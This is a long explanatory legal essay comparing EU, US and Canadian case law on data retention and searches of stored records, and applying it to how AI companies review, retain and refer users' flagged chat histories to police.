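In 2010 the German judges also required effective penalties for breaking the rules on stored data. EU law is less strict about evidence from an unlawful search. National law mostly decides whether a criminal court may use it, and the CJEU requires judges to disregard it only when it is technical evidence that is likely to weigh heavily and the defendant cannot comment on it effectively. H. K.'s win at the CJEU therefore did not guarantee her a better result in the national courts.

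### Where EU legislation stands in 2026

The EU has not had a general storage law since its Court of Justice struck down the directive in 2014. National laws have filled the gap unevenly, and opponents have had to challenge them one at a time. *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (April 2025), by the European digital-rights network EDRi, reported that the European Commission was expected to propose a new law in 2026. In June 2025 the Commission published a roadmap on police access to data, and storage by service providers was one of its main subjects. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on the text of any proposal, which commonly takes years.

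The 2024 ruling now lets lawmakers require general storage of IP addresses for ordinary crime if they can keep the datasets effectively separated. In Germany, Buschmann promised in 2022 to remove unjustified data storage from the law for good, but the coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to require providers to keep IP addresses and port numbers for three months.

A new EU law would most likely cover this sort of connection data, since a duty to keep the content of messages would conflict with the protection of the essence of the right to privacy. Depending on how it defined the services it covers, the law might also require chatbot providers to record when and from which IP address someone used an account. Those records would help reviewers recognise banned users who return, but would not show what anyone had typed.

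## What have American courts said about searching stored records?

American court cases mostly concern what the police must do before they search records that already exist. The judges have hardly addressed whether a state may have records kept about everybody, a question on which European judges spent much of their effort.

Most of these cases depend on whether looking at a stored record counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment. If it does, the police normally need a warrant, which a magistrate may issue only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime. Otherwise, the Fourth Amendment does not limit how far back they may look.

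### Carpenter and the trip back in time

The FBI was investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack shops and had the suspects' phone numbers. Phones regularly connect to nearby masts, and phone companies store a time-stamped record of each connection for their own business reasons. Prosecutors obtained the records of one suspect, Timothy Carpenter, under a statute that required only reasonable grounds to think they were relevant, a lower standard than probable cause. One company's records covered 127 days, gave his location about 101 times a day, and placed him near four of the robberies.

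In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), five of the Supreme Court's nine justices held that the government had conducted a search when it obtained a man's phone location records. The government had relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, which the Court developed in the 1970s for bank records and dialled phone numbers. The majority refused to extend the doctrine to location records because they reveal far more than a list of cheques, and because people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone and so don't really choose to share their location.

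The majority also worried that stored records let police look into the past. An officer who hides a GPS tracker under a car has to pick a suspect first, and learns only where the car goes from then on. With stored phone records, the officer can pick a suspect today and trace where that person went last spring. Because phone companies keep these records on all their customers, they have in effect already tailed everyone. The justices observed that police could go back as far as the companies kept the records, which at the time was up to five years. A personal chat account is in much the same position, except that the records can go back as far as the account does.

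The holding was narrower than the reasoning. A court had ordered Carpenter's other phone company to produce seven days of records, and the justices held that obtaining seven days was a search. They did not decide whether the police could obtain records covering a shorter period without triggering the Fourth Amendment. They also said the police may act without a warrant in emergencies, such as bomb threats, active shootings and child abductions.

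### Chatrie and the two-hour window

Prosecutors spent the next eight years arguing that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to requests for records covering a short enough period. The argument reached the Supreme Court in a case about a robbery in Midlothian, Virginia. In May 2019, an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union there and left on foot. The police had no suspect, but the robber had seemed to be talking on a phone.

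The police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose which phones were inside a certain area at a certain time. Google held the data in Location History, an optional service that recorded the positions of more than 500 million users' phones about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, including movements outside that area. The police then picked three, and Google named their owners. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight afterwards.

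The Supreme Court settled whether obtaining a short period of location history counts as a search in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, held that it does, even for two hours. She reasoned that a single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. More fundamentally, the Fourth Amendment makes no exception for short periods. In the Court's leading wiretap case, the police recorded only 18 minutes of conversation, and that was a search too. Kagan added that an exception would be hard to enforce. If it covered six hours, an officer could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

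The CJEU reached a similar conclusion about short periods in *Prokuratuur*, but Kagan added that a short period hardly restrains officers who can choose any two hours from a complete record, because with hindsight they already know which two hours they want. She called this "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit".

This is a useful warning for anyone designing a look-back window for chats. A rule that reviewers may read the 48 hours before a flag limits what they can see, because they don't choose when the flag occurs. A rule that they may read any 48 hours in the account would limit them much less, particularly if a program had first searched the whole history and shown them where to look.

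### Whose records are they?

The government also argued that Chatrie gave up his privacy by turning on an optional service that most Google account holders don't use. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, often warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, without explaining how often or how precisely it would record their location. She wrote that almost everything on a smartphone requires some sort of opt-in, so a rule that removed protection at each opt-in would protect very little. She compared location history to a personal journal, and to the emails, documents, photographs and calendars that people regard as their own even though Google stores them.

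Chat histories seem to fit that description well. People return to old conversations, continue them and delete them, which they don't do with the phone company's records. This makes it harder to argue that users give up all privacy by typing to a company, at least when the police are the ones reading. However, the Court limited its holding to location information and did not rule on conversations with an AI system.

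Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but based that conclusion on property law. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete his data, and Google had promised to protect it, so Gorsuch thought the data belonged to Chatrie, just as a car still belongs to its owner after a valet takes the keys. This approach would probably protect saved chats too, but it might give less protection to records a user can't see or delete, such as a classifier's score or a reviewer's notes.

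### The dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, whom Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett joined in part, thought the majority had abandoned the limits that made *Carpenter* tolerable. He argued that two hours of location data could not reveal the whole of someone's movements, that the boundary was centred on a credit union, a public place, and that Location History was optional in a way that connecting to a phone mast is not. He imagined a travel agency that kept a detailed record of a customer's trips in exchange for its advice, and said that in the nineteenth century the customer could not have objected if a grand jury had demanded the agency's records.

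Alito also objected to the Court deciding the case at all. Courts often admit evidence under an exception for police who relied on a warrant in good faith, and most of the appeals judges had already held that it applied in Chatrie's case. So the ruling will probably not free him.

Alito's best argument concerns where the new rule stops. Card payments can reveal which church someone supports and which clinic they visit, and it is hard to live without a bank card, yet the police still need no warrant for bank records. He also asked about Amazon purchases, Venmo payments and Google searches, which he thinks still fall squarely within the third-party doctrine. The majority gave no general test that would answer him. A chatbot conversation falls somewhere between a Google search and an email, which Kagan listed among a user's own papers. It looks closer to the email, because it consists of what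 a person wrote at length rather than a company's record of a transaction. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the police need a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of emails. But whether chatbot conversations get the same protection is not settled.

### The unfinished question of the warrant

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and several neighbouring states, to decide whether the Virginia warrant was lawful. According to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026), the Court also set aside two other geofence rulings on 30 June, one from Texas's highest criminal court and one from the Eleventh Circuit, and told those courts to reconsider in the light of *Chatrie*.

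Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought the staged review used in Virginia failed because the police had to convince a magistrate only once, at the start, and then chose for themselves which phones to follow further and which owners to identify. The warrant set no criteria for these choices beyond saying that the police would "attempt to narrow down the list". They first asked for the extra data on all 19 phones, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even among the nine they settled on, three phones led to places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

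Jackson's opinion is not binding, but any staged review of chats could share the weakness it identifies. Dividing a search into steps protects people only if someone has to justify each step. If the reviewer who wants to read more also decides whether there is reason to, the steps may only slow the reviewer down.

A more basic dispute is over whose records a search covers. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, in New Orleans, ruled that geofence warrants "are general warrants categorically prohibited by the ..." (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). To find the few phones inside a boundary, Google had to check the records of everyone who used the service, and on the Fifth Circuit's reasoning the police had therefore searched all of them. The opposing view is that only the matching accounts are searched, because the computer shows no one the contents of the rest. If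 the government ever ordered an AI company to scan all its users' chats for a particular phrase, the outcome of this dispute would decide whether any warrant could authorise the scan.

Orin Kerr, a law professor who filed a brief in *Chatrie*, thinks the Fifth Circuit is wrong. His article in Reason, *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026), argues that the first step of the Virginia warrant was constitutional but that it is unclear whether the second was. He thinks the Supreme Court has no interest in a categorical ban, but the justices left the Fifth Circuit's *Smith* decision in place, and judges in that circuit are refusing to sign such warrants. The Fourth Circuit scheduled argument on the Virginia warrant for 9 December 2026. Kerr expects it to disagree with the Fifth Circuit, which could send the case back to the Supreme Court.

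Google has meanwhile made this dispute largely obsolete. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The change protected users a year before the Supreme Court did, and that protection did not depend on how carefully a magistrate reviewed a warrant application.

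### Baltimore's aerial photographs

*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle*, an earlier Fourth Circuit case, concerned an archive that the police had created themselves. In 2020 Baltimore's police department hired a company to photograph the city from planes. According to Yu's article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, the planes covered an estimated 90% of the city for about 12 hours a day during a six-month trial. Each person showed up only as a dot, but after a crime, analysts could trace the dots near the scene backwards and forwards through the stored images.

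In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the full Fourth Circuit reversed a three-judge panel's decision upholding Baltimore's aerial surveillance programme. The panel had treated the programme as short-term tracking of people in public. The majority of the full court applied *Carpenter* and held that accessing the data was a search that required a warrant. The planes did not fly at night, and nobody could recognise a face in the images, but police could still identify people by following their daily trips between home and work, especially with the help of street cameras and number-plate readers.

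The court split eight to seven. MSBA, Maryland's state bar association, reported that Judge Paul Niemeyer called the majority opinion "the most stunning example of judicial overreach that I have ever witnessed". Even so, the majority's factual point about identification is hard to dispute, and it applies well beyond aerial photographs. Removing a name from a record doesn't make it anonymous if its contents trace one person's life. A chat history with the user's name deleted may still mention their street, employer and sister's wedding.

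The city ended the programme while the case was pending, deleted most of the images and argued that the judges had nothing left to decide. Justia's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) explains that the court disagreed because the police had kept the data that proved useful. The plaintiffs could still ask the court to stop the police from using it.

### Hasbajrami and the second look

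In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police obtained records from a third party. An AI company's reviewers start with chats the company already lawfully holds, so the closest American parallel is a case about messages the government already held.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. When an American writes to one of those foreigners, the government collects that message too. Agents can later search the database for an American's name or email address, which officials call a US person query and critics call a backdoor search.

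Federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident, in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to provide material support to terrorists. He appealed after learning that some of the evidence came from this kind of surveillance. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the collection itself. But it held that queries are "separate Fourth Amendment events", as quoted by EFF, and sent the case back because it did not know what queries the agents had run.

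The Second Circuit compared the database to a phone that the police lawfully take from someone they arrest, which they may keep but still need a warrant to search. The judges also worried that if agents could search a vast store of messages on the mere chance of finding something about a person, a programme aimed at foreigners would begin to work as a dragnet at home.

Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall of the federal trial court in Brooklyn ruled in December 2024 that such queries ordinarily need a warrant. The court released a declassified version of the ruling on 21 January 2025. According to Just Security's *Court Says Warrant Needed for U.S. Person Queries*, no court had held this before. Hall found that the agents had violated Hasbajrami's rights but declined to suppress the evidence (Marquis, 2025).

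The ruling has had limited effect. A trial court's decision does not bind other judges, and soon after this one was released, a critic in Lawfare stressed that it stood alone. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* reported that existing practice still did not require a warrant for these queries. The 2019 ruling carries more weight because it binds the federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. It established that a query needs its own justification, but did not establish that the justification must be a warrant.

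The argument against Hall's view is that the government collected the messages lawfully, and the police don't normally need permission to reread their own files. That works for a file about a suspect, where someone had a reason to collect each page. It is much weaker for a database that contains messages from people nobody suspected, where the query is the first time anyone has singled them out. A flagged user's old chats are like the messages in that database, because the company received them lawfully but nobody had a reason to read them until the flag.

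The Second Circuit and the EU's Court of Justice treat storing records and searching them as separate intrusions. The Second Circuit concluded that lawful collection does not excuse a careless search. The EU court concluded that unlawful storage remains unlawful however carefully the records are searched. A company that wanted to satisfy both courts would have to justify keeping its archive and each use of it.

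### The New York Times and OpenAI's chat logs

Only one of these disputes is about chatbot conversations, and it is a civil lawsuit rather than a police search. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other news publishers brought similar claims. The publishers sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI was still deleting chats when users asked it to, and the publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

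On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit in Manhattan federal court, ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ChatGPT's free and personal paid plans and most API traffic, but not business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) or ChatGPT's enterprise and education plans. As a result, OpenAI kept conversations that tens of millions of people had deleted, even though those people were not part of the lawsuit.

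One user asked to join the case to object to the order, calling it a mass surveillance programme. Wang refused the request and rejected the description because a private company was keeping its own data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, by agreement between the parties. The company kept the logs it had already set aside and had to continue preserving logs from certain accounts linked to the publishers.

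By then the two sides were arguing over how many logs the publishers could read. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and the two sides settled on a random sample of 20 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. It said that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If that figure is right, at most about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations given to the publishers' lawyers and experts would be relevant. That is about one in 10,000, compared with about one correct flag in 111 in the invented example of flagged accounts.

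Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce the whole sample. She accepted that the users' privacy interests were sincere, but held that they were only one factor and could not outweigh the logs' clear relevance and the small burden on OpenAI. She relied on three protections. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would first remove information that identified users, and a protective order restricted who could see the conversations and what they could do with them.

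She also reasoned that conversations without any copied text could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. Those conversations help show how common copying is, because someone who sees only conversations with copied text can't tell whether it happens in one conversation in ten or one in a million. A random sample is better than a search for measuring that rate, although researchers can often measure it without reading every conversation themselves.

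Wang refused to reconsider in December, and Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had cited an earlier case in which the Second Circuit was wary of handing over wiretapped calls. Stein distinguished it because the people on those calls did not know anyone was recording them, whereas ChatGPT users had voluntarily submitted their messages to OpenAI. The court was still issuing orders about the logs in March 2026. Less than six months after Stein's ruling, the Supreme Court rejected much the same argument about voluntary sharing in *Chatrie*. That decision does not overrule Stein, because it concerns government searches rather than evidence in a private lawsuit, but his reasoning would be harder to defend today.

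The Baltimore case illustrates why de-identification is probably the weakest of Wang's protections. Software can remove names, phone numbers and addresses fairly reliably, but a long conversation about a custody dispute in a small town may identify the people in it even without them. The protective order matters more because it forbids the lawyers from trying to identify the people they read about.

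### What "proportional" means in an American lawsuit

Wang and Stein both asked whether the request for logs was proportional, a considerably looser test than the European one of the same name. It comes from Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which each side may obtain evidence that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges must consider how important the issues are, how much money is at stake, which side has access to the information, what resources the parties have, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

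All six factors concern the lawsuit and its parties, and privacy is not one of them. A judge can count privacy as part of the burden, or protect it by restricting who sees the documents, but people outside the case depend on one of the parties to raise their interests. OpenAI did so here and also had a commercial reason to resist, so the users were lucky that their interests matched the company's.

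The rule also doesn't require a court to ask whether a search is necessary. OpenAI argued that its own search would expose far fewer people, but Stein answered that no authority required a court to order the least burdensome form of discovery. A European judge would have had to ask whether the narrower search would serve the purpose equally well. The publishers might still have won, because a filtered sample could not have shown how rare the copying was. But they would have had to explain why they needed 20 million conversations rather than 200,000, and the judge would then have had to weigh that need against the users' privacy.

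The difference is sharper for the May 2025 order, which required a company to keep the contents of conversations that users across much of the world had deleted, with no fixed end date and no link between any individual user and the alleged copying. The EU's judges struck down laws that covered far less revealing data and set a time limit. An AI company that defends its own reviews as "proportional" should specify which test it means, since a review of the same chats could pass the American test and fail the European one.

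## Do these rulings limit a private AI company?

Apart from the publishers' lawsuit over OpenAI's logs, the cases so far all limit what governments may do. OpenAI or Anthropic could open four years of a flagged user's chats without breaching the Fourth Amendment, the EU's Charter or the European Convention. The American rules that do apply to companies mostly govern what happens after a review, when a company passes chats to the police, while European and Canadian rules also cover the review itself.

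### When a company searches on the government's behalf

The Fourth Amendment applies to a private company that acts as an instrument or agent of the government. In the leading case, *Skinner* (1989), federal regulations authorised railways to test their staff for drugs and alcohol, forbade workers to refuse, and barred the railways from bargaining away their authority to test. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered the tests even though private employers carried them out.

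Courts have so far treated scanning by online services as private searches. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Rauch Sharak*, Google had flagged four files in a user's account as child abuse material, an employee had opened them, and a detective later viewed them without a warrant. The user argued that federal law had made Google an agent of the police by requiring companies that find such material to report it to the national clearinghouse. The court disagreed because Google had scanned on its own initiative, it had a business reason to keep such material off its service, and the statute expressly doesn't require companies to search. Park (2025), in the Columbia Law Review, calls the arrangement "Mandatory Reporting, Not Mandatory Searching".

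An AI company that reviews a user's history over a suspected shooting plot is even less likely to count as acting for the government, because that federal reporting duty covers sexual offences against children, not planned violence.

### What the reviewer opened affects what police may read

Police may repeat a private search without a warrant, but they need one to go beyond it. In *Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company opened a damaged package and found white powder. Federal agents could look again without a warrant because it was virtually certain that they would learn nothing new. In *Walter* (1980), a shipment of obscene films reached the wrong recipient, who read the labels on the boxes and held a film up to the light. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector. The Supreme Court held that they needed a warrant because this went further than the recipient's search.

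Suppose a flagged account holds 300 conversations, a reviewer reads 12, and the company gives the police all 300. Under this rule the police could read the 12 but would need a warrant for the other 288. In a similar case, *Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software found a match for one of an email's four attachments. The clearinghouse, which the court treated as part of the government, then opened the email and all four attachments. Judge Neil Gorsuch, who later joined the Supreme Court, found that this search went further than AOL's.

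A reviewer who reads more than necessary therefore widens what the police can read without asking a judge. How closely the reviewer reads may not matter much. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) treats the scope of a private search as a matter of "breadth" more than "depth", so a reviewer who skimmed all 300 conversations might have opened all of them to the police. If the reviewer stops at 12, the rest keep their protection. This is a good argument for staged review, and it doesn't depend on the reviewer's discretion.

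Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that only a company's software has checked. The Eleventh Circuit held that a hash match counts as a private search, because a Google employee had already seen an identical file and judged it illegal. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree, but the Second, Fourth and Ninth do not. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Google had matched 156 files and its staff had opened 31. A detective opened at least three that nobody at Google had looked at, and the judges held that she needed a warrant, comparing an unopened file to a sealed envelope. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Maher* (2024) reached the same result for a file that Google had reported without looking at it.

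A classifier's flag on a conversation is much weaker than a hash match. It is a prediction about words that perhaps no employee has read, and in the invented example fewer than one flag in a hundred was right, far short of virtual certainty. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) concerned a Google tool that also catches altered copies of known videos. The judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match, and declined to be the first. That may slightly understate the case law, because according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition, Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026), the state's highest court had accepted a match by PhotoDNA, software designed to catch altered copies, although nobody at Snapchat had watched the video. Still, if judges hesitate over near-copies of a known video, police would be unwise to open a chat that only a classifier had flagged.

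A reviewer who has read only a summary of an account is in much the same position as the man who read the film labels in *Walter*, so that case suggests that the police would need a warrant for the transcripts. It is less clear whether they would need one if an AI model had read the whole history and reported on it. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search has to involve a human.

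The rule has limited effect in practice because judges often admit the evidence anyway. Lowers's conviction stood because the police found the decisive evidence months later and by other means. Johnson's conviction stood because a magistrate had told the detective that he didn't need a warrant.

AI companies could try to avoid the question through their terms of service. The Fourth Circuit thought Google's warning about scanning reduced a user's privacy without ending it. A hotel guest expects the housekeeper to come in, but that doesn't mean the police may search the room. Other courts have been more willing to rely on the terms. In October 2026 the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari, Blocker v. United States* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether agreeing to such terms can authorise a warrantless search by the government. If it can, the police could read whatever an AI company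 chose to send them.

### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect messages held by service providers. The Act does not limit how far back a provider may review a user's messages, because its ban on unauthorised access exempts conduct authorised by the provider itself, according to the text reposted by the law firm Combs Waterkotte. Its main restriction is that a provider serving the public may not knowingly disclose the contents of its users' communications, even to the police, unless an exception applies.

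Two exceptions matter most for referral:

- **Emergencies.** A provider may give the government communications relating to an emergency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.
- **Self-protection.** A provider may disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. This suits an attack on the company's systems and hardly suits a plot against a school.

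Under the emergency exception, a reviewer who has read four years of chats to judge a threat may disclose only those that relate to it. The exception also fits OpenAI's old referral threshold better than its new one. The old threshold, "credible and imminent planning", is close to a description of an emergency, but a user who has named no target, means or time may not present a danger that requires disclosure "without delay". A court would probably defer to the company to some extent, because the exception requires only a good-faith belief, but a company that kept lowering its threshold would eventually lose that deference.

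All this assumes that the Act covers chatbots. It applies to "electronic communication services", which let people send and receive messages, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies are at least one of these. Courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is on the other end. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, criticize the Act's weaker protections for some content and want a single warrant rule. They argue elsewhere that a prompt is protected content. The Perkins Coie panelists agreed that many chatbots are probably covered, but said a court could decide otherwise because the Act's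 definitions are outdated.

Federal investigators seem to assume that the Act applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation case in which a suspect, known only by a username, told an undercover investigator about two distinctive ChatGPT prompts. In September 2025 the authorities obtained a warrant to OpenAI for the account that had submitted them. Pfefferkorn points out that the agent's affidavit relied on the Act, though she concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

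If a court held that the Act did not cover chatbots, neither its duty of confidentiality nor its warrant rule would apply to them. The company could then volunteer a user's entire history to the police, restrained only by its own promises and any other applicable law. Those promises differ between companies. OpenAI (2026) says in its policy on government requests that it gives American police the contents of chats only in response to a warrant or equivalent, or in an emergency. It normally tells the user first. Pfefferkorn notes that xAI's policy refers more loosely to legal process "such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

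OpenAI also requires each request to identify the account and specify a time period. It publishes no similar limit for its own reviewers.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly to companies, and judges interpret it in light of the same Charter that the Court of Justice relied on to strike down the Data Retention Directive. A company may collect personal data only for specified purposes, use no more than those purposes require, and keep it no longer than necessary. Every use also needs a legal basis. For safety reviews, the most likely basis is the company's "legitimate interests", which applies only if the interest is real, the review is necessary to serve it, and the user's interests and rights don't outweigh it. This is close to the proportionality test, except that the company applies it first and a regulator checks it later,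 if at all.

The Court of Justice has already used these rules against private companies. In 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, it held that Meta could not use all the personal data it held for targeted advertising without any limit in time or any distinction between types of data. Preventing a murder is a much better reason to use personal data than advertising, but a review of everything a user has ever typed also has no time limit and makes no distinction between types of data. In 2023 the court ruled against German credit agencies that copied insolvency records from a public register and kept them for three years, although the register deleted them after six months.

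Another 2023 ruling could help users find out about reviews. A Finnish bank's staff had looked at the data of a customer who also worked there. The judges held that he was entitled to know when and why they had looked, but not normally who they were. A European ChatGPT user could likewise ask when and why reviewers had looked at their data. The company might be able to refuse during an investigation, but would find it harder to refuse a user it had cleared a year earlier.

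Another 2023 ruling involving Meta is the hardest to reconcile with referring users to the police. The court held that a private company can't, in principle, treat helping the police to detect crime as its own legitimate interest, because that is unrelated to its business. Yet under the GDPR's preamble, reporting possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases should count as a legitimate interest. The two are consistent if a company may report what it comes across while protecting its service, but may not search old conversations mainly to find things to report. On that reading, a reviewer who has already decided on a ban would need a separate reason to keep looking for material that might interest the police.

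Regulators have done little to test these principles on safety reviews. Their best-known chatbot cases concern other matters. Italy, for example, fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million over its legal basis for using people's data and its weak age checks. Companies therefore have principles to follow, but no European decision on whether reviewing a year of a user's history goes back too far.

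### Does the Digital Services Act cover a chatbot?

The EU's Digital Services Act places two relevant duties on "hosting services", which store information that users provide. If they suspend an account for breaking their terms, they must give the user specific reasons, including the facts they relied on and whether they used automated means. If they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, they must promptly tell the authorities. A suspicion that such a crime "is likely to take place" is enough, which is well below OpenAI's old referral threshold.

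It is uncertain whether an AI assistant is a hosting service. ChatGPT stores what users type so they can return to it, as a cloud drive does, but its model writes the other half of each conversation. The argument that storing prompts counts as hosting seems fairly strong. If a court accepted it, a banned European user could demand more than a form letter about the ban, and OpenAI would have to report some threats that it is now allowed to keep to itself.

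OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, far above the 45 million at which the European Commission can impose extra duties on a search engine. Those duties concern risks to society as a whole and would not by themselves make the reporting duty apply.

Even where the reporting duty applies, it doesn't require a company to review a user's history. The duty begins when the company becomes aware of relevant information, and the Act forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor. According to its preamble, the Act gives hosting services no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes.

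### Canada's reasonable person

PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for companies, lets them collect, use or disclose personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Users can't waive this limit by accepting a company's terms. To apply it, the Federal Court has asked whether a measure meets a specific need and whether it passes what are in effect the tests of suitability, necessity and balancing. Canadian law therefore holds private companies to a standard very similar to the proportionality test.

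The Federal Court asked those questions in 2004 about cameras a railway company had installed in its yard. The judge allowed them, partly because nobody viewed the recordings unless there had been an incident. A flag is a similar trigger for reviewing stored chats, though a camera in a rail yard records far less about anyone than a chatbot does.

PIPEDA also allows a company to tell the police on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, the company may tell whoever needs to know, but must then inform the user in writing without delay. The law probably would not have stopped OpenAI from referring the Tumbler Ridge account, but did not require it to. As Giansante wrote in May 2026, Canada had no clear legal framework that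 required AI companies to alert the authorities.

### Should companies follow the courts' reasoning anyway?

Much of what troubled the judges about phone records, such as the secrecy and the number of innocent people affected, also applies to chat archives. Pfefferkorn says more than a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT each week, which is more people than the EU's storage directive covered. Chats also reveal more than call records do, and EFF argues that people can reasonably expect privacy in a question to a chatbot, just as in an email.

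The best argument against the comparison is that users chose the company. A ChatGPT user can delete their chats or switch to a competitor, but nobody can opt out of a national storage law. Some judges have also relied on the companies' terms as written. PYMNTS reports that a judge held that a defendant named Heppner's conversations with Claude were not privileged, in part because the provider may retain users' data and share it with regulators. That case concerned lawyer-client confidentiality, which is easily lost, so it doesn't show that users have no privacy interest, but it does show how little protection they can count on after accepting the terms.

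Leaving also protects a user's future chats better than their past ones. Someone who closes a Claude account today can't withdraw a chat that a classifier flagged last month, and Anthropic may keep that chat for two years. If they switch to a competitor, it will probably scan their conversations too.

A second objection is that a company, unlike a state, can't imprison people and can only close their accounts. This is a good reason to demand less of a review that can end only in a ban. Losing ChatGPT is a nuisance for most people, though it may cost a freelance programmer their income. But the objection fails once a review can lead to a referral to the police, which may send armed officers to someone's door. The courts' reasoning therefore applies most strongly to reviews of suspected violence, where the case for looking further back is also strongest.

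One of the courts' safeguards is that police can ask a judge before searching an archive, but an AI company has no judge to ask. It could appoint an independent reviewer, but it would also have to pay them.

### When referral stops being voluntary

Governments have begun to expect referrals, which makes a company's review more like a government's. In the United States, it matters whether a law requires companies to report or to search. A law that made AI companies report threats they already knew about would resemble the rule for child abuse images, which has survived nearly every challenge. Requiring them to read the past year of every flagged user's chats would be much closer to the railway tests in *Skinner*. Those reviews could need warrants, and courts might exclude the evidence they produced. Legislators who want convictions therefore have a practical reason to keep the searches voluntary.

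A private search can also become a government search without any new law if police ask for it or help with it. In an earlier Wisconsin case, a man under arrest had swallowed a bag of suspected heroin, and an officer helped hospital staff give him a laxative. The court called this a joint endeavour and treated it as a government search. If a detective who receives a referral asks the company to keep reading and report back, a court might treat that reading the same way. It is safer for the company to preserve the account and let the police get a warrant. OpenAI will preserve records for 90 days at the request of American authorities, and for another 90 if they ask again.

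Reporting duties can also produce so many reports that important ones get lost. Google sent the clearinghouse 547,875 reports of child abuse material in 2020. The report about Lowers went to a sheriff's office in the wrong part of Virginia, where no one reviewed it for almost six months. A warning about a shooting would be useless after that long. Mike Zajko, a sociologist quoted by BetaKit, says the police also lack the expertise to evaluate much of what passes through ChatGPT, including messages from people in mental health crises.

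In Europe, a clear legal duty to report would give companies the legal basis that the 2023 Meta ruling may deny them, because they would be obeying the law rather than claiming the police's aims as their own. But judges could then test that duty against the Charter. If a national law also required companies to store chats or search old ones, all the rulings on general storage would become directly relevant.

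Canada has come closest to making the change. After meeting OpenAI in February 2026, Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened to legislate unless the company changed its approach. Giansante reports that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, also talked to Sam Altman about a protocol under which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

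If OpenAI chose and instructed those experts, they would be an outside check on its own reviewers. But if the government did, they would be reading the conversations on its behalf, and Canada's constitutional protection against unreasonable searches would probably apply to how much of an account they could open.

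## Does the prospect of later review change what people ask?

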